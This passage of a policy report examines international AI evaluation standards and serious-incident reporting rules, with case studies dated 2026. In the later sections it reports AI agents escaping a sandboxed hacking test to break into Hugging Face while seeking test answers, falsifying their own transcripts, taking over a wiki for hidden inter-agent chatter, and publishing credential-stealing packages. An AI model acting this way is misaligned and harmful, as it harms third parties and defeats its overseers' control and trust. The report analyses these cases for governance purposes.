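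GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on the same day as the Call, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A six-week pilot falls short of that standard.

### Secrets, shortages and goodwill

Companies reasonably worry that evaluators will leak secrets. The probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal details of its design, and a version without safeguards could help someone carry out a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies may also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

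Other industries manage the risk of leaks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and rooms that documents cannot leave. Evaluators can also study parts of a model's internals through a controlled connection while the model stays on the company's servers. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* concludes that security concerns should not impede evaluations that matter for safety. The risk of leaks justifies careful arrangements, but it is a poor reason to refuse all access, because companies already trust thousands of their own employees with the same secrets.

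Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a company that sees them in advance can train its model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptography and special hardware that would let an evaluator test a model without either side revealing confidential material to the other. These tools still need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably on the largest models.

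The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, roughly one person for each company that received the Office's first information requests in August. If a single embedded team needs six people, the unit could fill six teams, with nobody left to read the other companies' reports.

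Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology. Standard contracts would save time on negotiation, and small organisations could form consortia to cover more subjects. These measures would help, but most qualified people could also work for the companies they would be evaluating, usually for more money.

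More access will not help evaluators who don't know what to look for. Three days after the Call, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the question of how to make the results of embedded evaluation useful. One answer is Apollo's approach of testing specific claims. If a company claims "our monitors cover every agent", for example, an evaluator can look for an unmonitored agent, which would prove the claim wrong.

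Evaluators still depend on companies' goodwill. METR let companies drop out quietly and challenged only some redactions, partly because it needs good relations with them to do its work. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Those protections would make evaluators more willing to criticize companies, but would not require companies to invite them back.

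OpenAI can refuse any request from Transluce for more access during the pilot, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This puts some pressure on OpenAI to grant the requests.

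## Common standards and access to evaluation in every region

One government may not accept a test that satisfies another. A regulator in Oslo or Nairobi needs to know what the British institute's testers looked for and how they worked before it can rely on their assessment of a model. Otherwise, it has to repeat the test itself. The common standards in the Call would let a country use results from abroad, and access to expertise in every region would let it check those results or produce its own.

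### What two countries would have to agree on

Governments have solved a similar problem for chemicals. Since 1981, OECD members have accepted one another's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and principles of good practice. Government inspectors check that laboratories follow these principles. Non-members can join the arrangement, as South Africa and Singapore have done. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical.

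An agreement of this kind for AI models would have to settle at least:

- **The risks.** The classified American benchmark measures hacking ability, so a score on it tells a European regulator nothing about harmful manipulation, which the EU Code also covers.
- **The thresholds.** Countries need one threshold for which models to test, where the EU and California differ by a factor of ten. They need another for which results are unacceptable, and hardly anyone outside China has put a number on that.
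- **The test procedure.** Testers have to use the same version of the model, with its safeguards either on or off, and give it comparable instructions, tools and numbers of attempts.
- **The reporting format.** A reader abroad needs enough detail to repeat the test, but some details would help an attacker. Canada's AI safety institute recommends openness about purpose and method while withholding, for example, data on biological weapons, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Regulators would probably need a confidential version of each report as well as a public one.
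- **The tester's competence.** Accreditation bodies check laboratories that test water or steel against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and many recognise one another's decisions. Evaluators of frontier models have no comparable scheme.

### How one model got three scores

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. One of their tests, SQuAD 2.0, asks questions about short passages. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, and a good model admits this instead of making something up. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these results:

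| Institute | How it put the questions | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No worked examples; step-by-step reasoning; detailed instructions | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Four worked examples; basic instructions | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | No worked examples; basic instructions | 73.3 |

If all three countries legally required a score of at least 75, Britain would refuse the model, while Singapore and the United States would accept it. If they raised the threshold to 80, Singapore would refuse it too. The three institutes used the same model and benchmark, and Britain and the United States reported margins of error below half a point. The scores differed mostly because of how the testers asked the questions.

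If the test measured a dangerous ability, a high score would count against the model, so the institute that worked hardest to bring out the ability would be the one to fail it. A company that could choose where its model was tested would have a reason to pick the least thorough institute. Mutual acceptance would make this worse, because other countries would have to accept the lenient result. Countries would therefore have to agree on a minimum level of testing effort before they promised to accept one another's results.

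Some of the disagreement in the pilot came from errors. On a test of school mathematics, Singapore's institute first recorded a score of 89.9 per cent, well below the other two. The institutes compared code and transcripts and traced the differences to the limit on answer length and the way the software read the answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, close to the American 96.4.

### What the International Network has produced

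The three institutes ran this pilot for what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They dropped "safety" from the name a year later, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

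Half of these members did not sign the Call, including the United States, which has the leading developers, and the United Kingdom, which has the most experienced public testers. The Network is therefore a better place to work out common methods than the group of signatories. But its members do not all want the same thing from it. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network as well as for rigorous measurement.

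#### The joint tests

The second joint exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work in ten languages. Singapore's institute led it and ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on requests involving crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, even in Japanese and Mandarin. In Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. These findings are only indicative because most languages had a single test run and few people to check the answers.

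The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, agents behaved safely in only about 40 per cent of the English tests, and the best result in any language was about 57 per cent. The best results in the earlier exercise were about 99 per cent. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison does not prove much, but it suggests that a model's safety in conversation does not reliably predict its safety as an agent.

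The exercise also found weaknesses in the testing methods. Institutes often use one AI model to grade another because human review is slow and expensive. The two AI graders tested disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases and were too lenient in most languages. In the cybersecurity tests, agents had run into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. A tester who did not read the transcripts could blame these failures on the model and wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

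*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) found no published joint exercise in the 16 months after this one. None of the three exercises was meant to decide whether a model was fit for release, and the models tested are far behind today's frontier.

#### The first common guide

The Network has meanwhile turned to writing guidance. By early 2026 its members had agreed that evaluators should describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and take account of different languages and cultures. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists questions the members had not settled, such as how much to keep secret and how rigid a report template should be.

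The first guide from the Network (NAAIMES), *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It recommends trying out prompts on one set of questions and reporting results from another, keeping full logs, and checking automatic graders against human judgement.

This guide would have explained why the three scores in the pilot differed, but it would not have removed the differences. Evaluators who follow it always grade answers in the same way, but they may adapt their prompts to a model when they want to find out what it can do. Two institutes could therefore follow the guide and still report 73.3 and 82.7.

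The guide also leaves out much of what worries the Call's signatories. It does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave or the interpretation of results. The Network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

### Standards bodies, the EU Code and the G7

Other organisations are working on different parts of a common standard. The position in early December 2026 was:

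| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Network guide | Procedure for automated tests | Finished, July 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management at companies that provide AI systems | Finished, July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Draft |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Finished, 2023 |
| EU Code of Practice | Risks, assessments and reports for the most capable models | Finished, July 2025 |
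| Hiroshima framework | A common questionnaire for companies | In use since February 2025; updated May 2026 |

The European drafts come from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, which bring together Europe's national standards organisations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act, once the Commission has approved the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

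*EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) presents EN 18286 as the first standard written to support the Act. The Commission announced its listing on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026). The standard is mainly for providers of high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring and lending (StandICT.eu, *Artificial intelligence*). It sets out how a company should organise its work and contains no test for a frontier model. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, has the same limitation.

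The two drafts may come closer to the Call's concerns. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the cybersecurity draft both went out to national members for comment in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the cybersecurity draft's publication date.

The EU Code of Practice is the closest thing to a common standard for frontier models now in use. Most of the leading Western developers have signed it. The Code gives them a shared list of risks and requires evaluations that others can reproduce, and a company that sells the same model worldwide has little reason to run a separate process for each market. But under the AI Act, the Code is a stopgap until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists. Each company also judges whether its own model passes, so two signatories could get the same test result and reach opposite conclusions.

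The Hiroshima process contributes only its questionnaire, which makes companies easier to compare. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the G7 leaders' texts from the Évian summit in June 2026 did not mention the process, which had been updated a month earlier.

China is building alternatives. In July a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their testing resources, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that no Western countries and few African countries took part. If both efforts grow, countries may end up with two common standards, and a company would have to satisfy both.

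### Who can test and who cannot

Of the twenty countries whose leaders signed the Call, only Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore have their own institute in the Network. The eight EU members are represented through the AI Office. The remaining eight have no seat: Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Norway is among them even though its prime minister started the initiative. These eight countries may well have capable researchers, but none has a public body that takes part in the joint tests.

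**Singapore** has the most to offer the others. Its institute led one joint exercise and half of another, and it uses Moonshot, open-source testing software that anyone can adopt. But none of the leading frontier developers is based there, so it needs their cooperation to test a model before release.

Kenya is the Network's only African member. Its staff translated test questions into Kiswahili and checked the answers, and in the third exercise they designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Apart from the two leaders, only Kenya and France added tasks. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself in any exercise. Its institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own.

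This division of labour may have affected the results. Automatic grading of the agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice the mistakes in Kiswahili did not control the graders. Adan and colleagues do not claim that one caused the other. They also note that Canada, a rich country, has no record of running models either, so Kenya's role may have been a choice.

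**South Africa** has expertise but no institute in the Network. Researchers from two Johannesburg universities used university hardware, rented computing and volunteers to develop SAfriSenti, which tests how well models recognise sentiment in African languages. The company Lelapa AI trained and tested a small language model on eight processors that Microsoft provided free. Neither project looked for dangerous abilities or documented access to a commercial model before that model's release. A South African institute could recruit from such groups, but it would need funding that lasts beyond individual projects.

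**Kazakhstan**, like Singapore, Estonia and Iceland, has a seat on a commission that the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch in July. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which is a worthy cause but will not get any models tested. Neither the second nor the third joint exercise included Kazakh. Kazakhstan could start by contributing native speakers and local test questions, as Kenya did, while using safety results from elsewhere.

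#### What access would have to include

More computing power would not be enough by itself. A study of AI and fetal ultrasound, led from Barcelona, used scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer graphics card. Its African co-authors are credited with collecting images, but not with any part in the design or analysis. They lacked authority over the study, and perhaps specialist training, but the work did not require expensive hardware.

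Adan and colleagues therefore propose that every participant in future joint tests lead work on at least one type of harm, including the scoring. Each participant should also have direct access to models and computing power on written terms that last several years, and be free to publish separately and reuse the tools. These conditions are demanding, and an institute with five employees might reasonably prefer to specialise, but they would define "access" specifically enough for a government to request it and an outsider to check it.

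The cheapest option for a country without an institute is to accept foreign evaluation results. The country still needs a few people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one, and they could also test for local problems, such as fraud in the national language. In its published advice for evaluators with few resources, France's institute recommends first asking what decision a test is supposed to inform. Neighbouring countries could also share an institute, much as the EU's members share the AI Office.

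### What the UN offers

The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members from all UN regions and is co-chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report, published in July 2026, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries. The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

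The panel gives a small ministry a reliable summary of the science, written by neither a company nor a rival government. It would be most useful to countries that cannot afford their own experts. The EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, praises the panel as a source of facts for policymakers' decisions. But the panel reviews evidence and does not test models, so it cannot tell a government whether an upcoming model is safe.

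All 193 UN members had seats at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This helps explain why the Call links the two. A government with no testers is more likely to support common safety standards if they come with training and access.

Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue* reports that the EU used the Dialogue to ask for more compatible rules, so that companies could not exploit differences between countries, and for help building the skills that developing countries need to evaluate AI. The Dialogue has no laboratory and cannot adopt standards, and its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. It can create demand for evaluation, but its members will have to provide the funding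 and testers.

### Whether it is too early

Common standards could make bad methods hard to change, because international committees revise standards slowly and companies that have paid to comply with a standard tend to resist changing it. In 2024 the institutes suspected that two of the three tests in their pilot were too easy to separate the best models, and a standard built on those tests would now be useless. A standard that relied on automatic graders in 2025 would have included their errors in Kiswahili.

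Haste can add to the problem, as the European standards bodies have shown. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a favourable response in consultation can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but a standard could take effect with faults that reviewers had already pointed out. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission for more openness about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

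Adan and colleagues warn that well-equipped organisations have written most of the minimum standards for independent evaluation so far, and may have assumed resources that others lack. Standards that only a few rich institutes can meet would leave most countries as dependent as before.

Countries already test AI models with weak methods, and without coordination they use different ones and find their mistakes later. Singapore's mathematics score, for example, stayed wrong until two other institutes compared their work with Singapore's. Some parts of a standard would also remain useful as tests change. Testers will still need to record the model version, the prompts and the full transcripts, and those records would let another country re-examine an old result with better methods.

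This reply is convincing for records and reports but much less so for pass marks, because nobody yet knows which score on which test would show that a frontier model is safe. Governments could agree on the records now and put an expiry date on any list of approved tests. Each country would decide for itself what result is good enough, as it does with chemicals.

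## Reporting serious incidents to the authorities

Tests before release will miss some dangers, so governments also need to be told when a model does damage or gets out of its developer's control. The Call asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, which they can do only if someone has reported the incidents to them. In LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that reporting duties protect regulators from "unknown unknowns", dangerous models they have no useful information about.

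### The path of a report

Someone has to notice an incident before a company can report it. The company may find it through its own monitoring or hear about it from the victim, an employee or a stranger. Küsters warns in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that being able to spot trouble in one AI agent's written reasoning is very different from detecting it across millions of such records and raising an alarm. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages there in two months, mostly to communicate with one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the EU Code lists public forums among the places a company can monitor for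 signs of trouble.

The company then decides on its own whether the event meets the legal definition, which it has an obvious incentive to read narrowly. Evidence may also disappear while its lawyers review the event, because systems overwrite their logs. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission therefore wants companies to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong.

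The first notice has to be quick, so it can be short and leave the explanation to follow-up reports. A company still trying to stop an attack seldom knows what caused it. Under the EU Code, a company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California makes follow-up reports optional and requires only a short, plain description of the incident, its date, the reason it must be reported and whether it involved internal use of a model.

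What happens after a report depends on the authority's powers. In Europe, a report can lead to questions from the AI Office and eventually to a fine. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. But LawAI notes that SB 53 does not let the office order a technical investigation or warn other developers that might have the same weakness.

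### What to report, how fast and to whom

| Rules | What a company must report | First notice | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
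| EU Code of Practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | AI Office |
| SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority |
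| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as SB 53 | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | No separate duty to report an incident; large developers must have a system for handling safety accidents | None | The Ministry of Science and ICT receives the results of their risk management |
| Cybersecurity incident rules (China) | Network incidents that officials' criteria grade as "relatively major" or worse | 4 hours for most companies; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial cyberspace authority; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police |

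The Code's deadlines start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident. A company with poor monitoring can therefore meet the deadline even if it reports long after the incident.

China's deadline is by far the shortest, but it comes from a general network security law, so a model that deceived its developer without disturbing a network would not trigger it. China's rules for generative AI require providers to report illegal content they discover, which is also a different concern from loss of control.

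The EU's definition fits frontier models badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. They added general-purpose models to the Act later and did not adapt the definition. Providers of high-risk systems will have a separate reporting duty under Article 73. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* provides a form for these reports. But the EU has since postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, as 高 reports.

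### What the definitions leave out

The American definition, which California, New York and Illinois share, misses most intrusions. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of its four categories require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to tell California under this definition until somebody got hurt, whereas under the EU Code it would have to report the theft within five days.

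Almost no incident reporting rules cover near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm, as safety engineers usually do. According to Hennis, signatories of the EU Code must consider near misses when they look for risks, and may have to reassess their framework or update their report on a model because of them. They don't have to report each near miss when it happens.

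A duty to report every near miss would be unworkable, since models probably attempt forbidden things in tests every day and usually fail. Bastians and Herbosch would limit the duty to near misses that reveal a material increase in the systemic risk from a model. That is sensible, but a company can't apply the limit without judging whether the risk has materially increased, which is what the authority wants to find out. LawAI's separate recommendations for California mostly avoid this problem by listing events that anyone could observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. They would also include near misses that the developer considers important.

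California and the EU both have trouble covering internal use, for different reasons. California's SB 53 covers unreleased models, but only above its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The EU has a lower threshold, but its duties depend on whether a model is on the market. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's officials to recommend a definition that covers loss of control. The incident that prompted the order involved both difficulties.

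### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with reduced safeguards and in an environment that should have had no internet access. The models got online anyway and, without human direction, broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to the unreleased model and says the models obtained limited private data from Hugging Face.

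| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent behaving oddly and some forbidden internet access |
| 10 to 12 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, which it has reported to law enforcement |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert about its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
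| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that its models had also used accounts on a few other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish their own investigation |

Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI, the company responsible, knew about it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent was behind the intrusion, but not whose. Citing Reuters, Porcaro (2026) notes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its own role.

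OpenAI also had earlier warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) examined. When agents caused an outage at the start of July, the leaders who handled it did not know how significant the forbidden internet access in May had been. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found and restarted the tests. Nobody outside the company knew enough to suggest waiting. A duty to report the May incident would have given an authority about six weeks to ask questions before the break-in.

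#### Who told the European Union

Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. But according to the unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had had an incident of its own, informed the Commission "bilaterally" before the incidents became public. If the official is right, OpenAI informed the Commission on 20 or 21 July, since it had not made the connection any earlier.

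Both accounts could be true. A confidential message to the Commission does not automatically reach a member of the European Parliament, so Benifei may have learned about it from the blog. His complaint is a stronger criticism of the arrangement than of OpenAI, because legislators who want to know whether their law works have to wait for the company to make a public announcement.

#### How the deadlines would have applied

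OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July. Counting from that day, the EU Code required a report on a cybersecurity breach by 25 July. The bilateral message came well before then, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the hack to the AI Office. OpenAI therefore probably met the deadline.

California's deadline for reporting the incident would have been 4 August, if the incident qualified. New York's law was not yet in force, but its deadline would have been 23 July. South Korea has no deadline for individual incidents. A Chinese company whose models did the same on a Chinese network would have had four hours to report it, if the incident was serious enough.

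### Whether the report was legally owed

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident in Europe, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to, partly because they dispute whether the incident caused the kind of harm that must be reported. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and there is no sign of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining category is serious harm to property, which under the Act seems to mean damage to physical things.

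The Commission has tried to fix this in its guidelines, which count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The phrase could mean attacks on a model, but the guidelines also give the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems. Bastians and Herbosch infer that the model can be the attacker. They are probably right, though the guidelines do not bind courts. The Code requires signatories to assess the risk of cyberattacks by their models, so it would be odd if actual attacks did not count as serious incidents.

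The harder dispute is whether the reporting duty covers models that are not yet on the market. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Küsters thinks this likely puts the incident outside the duty. Others consider that reading absurd once an agent is operating outside the laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent operating in the real world. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though legislators were presumably thinking of planned tests.

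The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

The Commission has a better argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, a day before the agents first got into accounts at Hugging Face. The Act covers incidents to which a model contributed indirectly, so Sol did not have to be the main cause. Once Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, a useful report also had to describe the unreleased research model. On this reading, OpenAI probably did owe the report. If it had tested only the research model that week, it might well not have owed one, even though Hugging Face would have suffered much the same attack.

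#### The same incident in California

In California, only the deception category could apply. It requires that a model used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The test here was designed to bring out hacking, so the exclusion for tests does not clearly cover deception.

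Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the incident was so far from causing mass death or a billion dollars of damage. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also says the incident likely fell below the states' thresholds.

The case for reporting later became stronger. According to Bastians and Herbosch, some of the agents had falsified their own transcripts, which looks a lot like deception. OpenAI also publicly called the incident a "warning shot", which would be hard to reconcile with telling California that the risk had not materially increased. Still, a company can hardly be expected to finish that analysis in 15 days. It is also unclear whether the unreleased model exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and Sol's smaller role might not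 satisfy the condition.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts such reports from requests for public records.

### Incidents that outsiders found

OpenAI's conduct in two other cases suggests that it had no settled view of its duty to report. It confirmed on 5 September that its agents had taken over the German wiki. Two days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had sent an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). He would not say when it had arrived. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported this incident, but Regnier's on-the-record confirmation is better evidence. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI did not report it before it became public.

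Hennis thinks the law may not have required OpenAI to file the wiki report. A dormant website full of agents' chatter falls far short of serious harm to property, and The Next Web found no evidence that the agents stole anything. Hennis suggests that relying on a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad just after OpenAI promised to disclose more.

The other case was arguably worse, but OpenAI did not report it. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, according to Bastians and Herbosch. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Independent researchers made the incident public on 11 September, and a week later the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had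 filed no formal report.

Severity doesn't explain why OpenAI reported the wiki incident but not the RubyGems one. If OpenAI believed its own account, both were too minor to report. The authorities didn't notice either incident until outsiders investigated.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources thought the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would make the reporting question less important in these cases, because the Commission could pursue the companies for what went wrong before the incidents. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its questions.

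### The September pause

OpenAI halted some development for two weeks in August, which the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) linked to the break-in. On 20 September, the day before the leaders published the Call, the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November paper, describes the new containment rules that followed.

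Suppose the model reached the internet but damaged nothing and entered nobody else's systems. None of the harms in the EU's definition occurred. OpenAI could argue that there was no serious cybersecurity breach either, since the model attacked no one. The AI Office could answer that getting around containment is itself a breach related to the model. But Sol was not involved this time, so it could not bring the incident under the Act. If the incident involved only an unreleased research model, OpenAI could also rely on the exemption for research.

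Without an injury, three of California's four reporting categories don't apply. The fourth requires both deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk, and limited internet access alone isn't enough to prove either. The result would be the same in New York, while South Korea would expect the company to handle the problem rather than report it. China's rules would apply only if the incident did enough harm to a network.

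So OpenAI probably had no duty to report an event that it considered serious enough to stop its most important work for eleven days. A company knows far more than a regulator about which surprises are worrying, and because stopping a major training run is expensive, doing so suggests that the company is seriously concerned. A law could therefore require a report whenever a developer interrupts frontier training for safety reasons. Some companies might then keep training to avoid the paperwork, so the report would have to be short and carry no penalty.

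LawAI's list for California would cover the September incident if the model had circumvented OpenAI's controls. It might not cover the incident if an engineer had left a connection open, though OpenAI could still have to report it as a near miss.

### How many reports there are

Neither California nor the AI Office had published a total number of incident reports by early December 2026. California's first annual summary is due in 2027 and will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. In Europe, the Commission or the press has confirmed at least two reports from OpenAI, about the Hugging Face and wiki incidents. Anthropic also told the Commission about its own incident, but it is not clear whether the message counted as a formal report. There have therefore been at least two reports, or three if Anthropic's message counts, but this minimum is very little evidence of how often models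 misbehave.

Even a complete count of incidents would be hard to interpret. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a federal bill, notes that escapes can stop because a model no longer tries to escape or because it tries only when nobody is watching. The post rightly considers the second more worrying, but both would lead to fewer reports. A rise in reports could likewise reflect better monitoring rather than more incidents. The authorities would learn more from how each company detected its incidents and how long detection took.

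### Whether strict duties discourage candour

If a company expects a fine, its lawyers will write the report, and its engineers may stop putting their suspicions in writing. Laseter argues more generally in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) that policy should above all encourage rapid disclosure, and that rules which accidentally discourage voluntary reports could leave everyone less informed. California already has a version of this problem. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of internal risks, so a developer that assesses less has less to report.

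The software industry has a related worry that regulators will receive too many reports. BSA (2025), a trade association, urged the Commission to concentrate on serious harms. It was commenting on the rules for high-risk systems, but the argument also applies here, because the AI Office's small evaluation team could miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones.

But voluntary disclosure worked poorly in 2026. Outsiders exposed the wiki and RubyGems cases, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found no information about an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. The company announced one on 16 September 2026, after both cases had become public. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information now attract more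 scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A reporting duty for all companies would remove that disadvantage.

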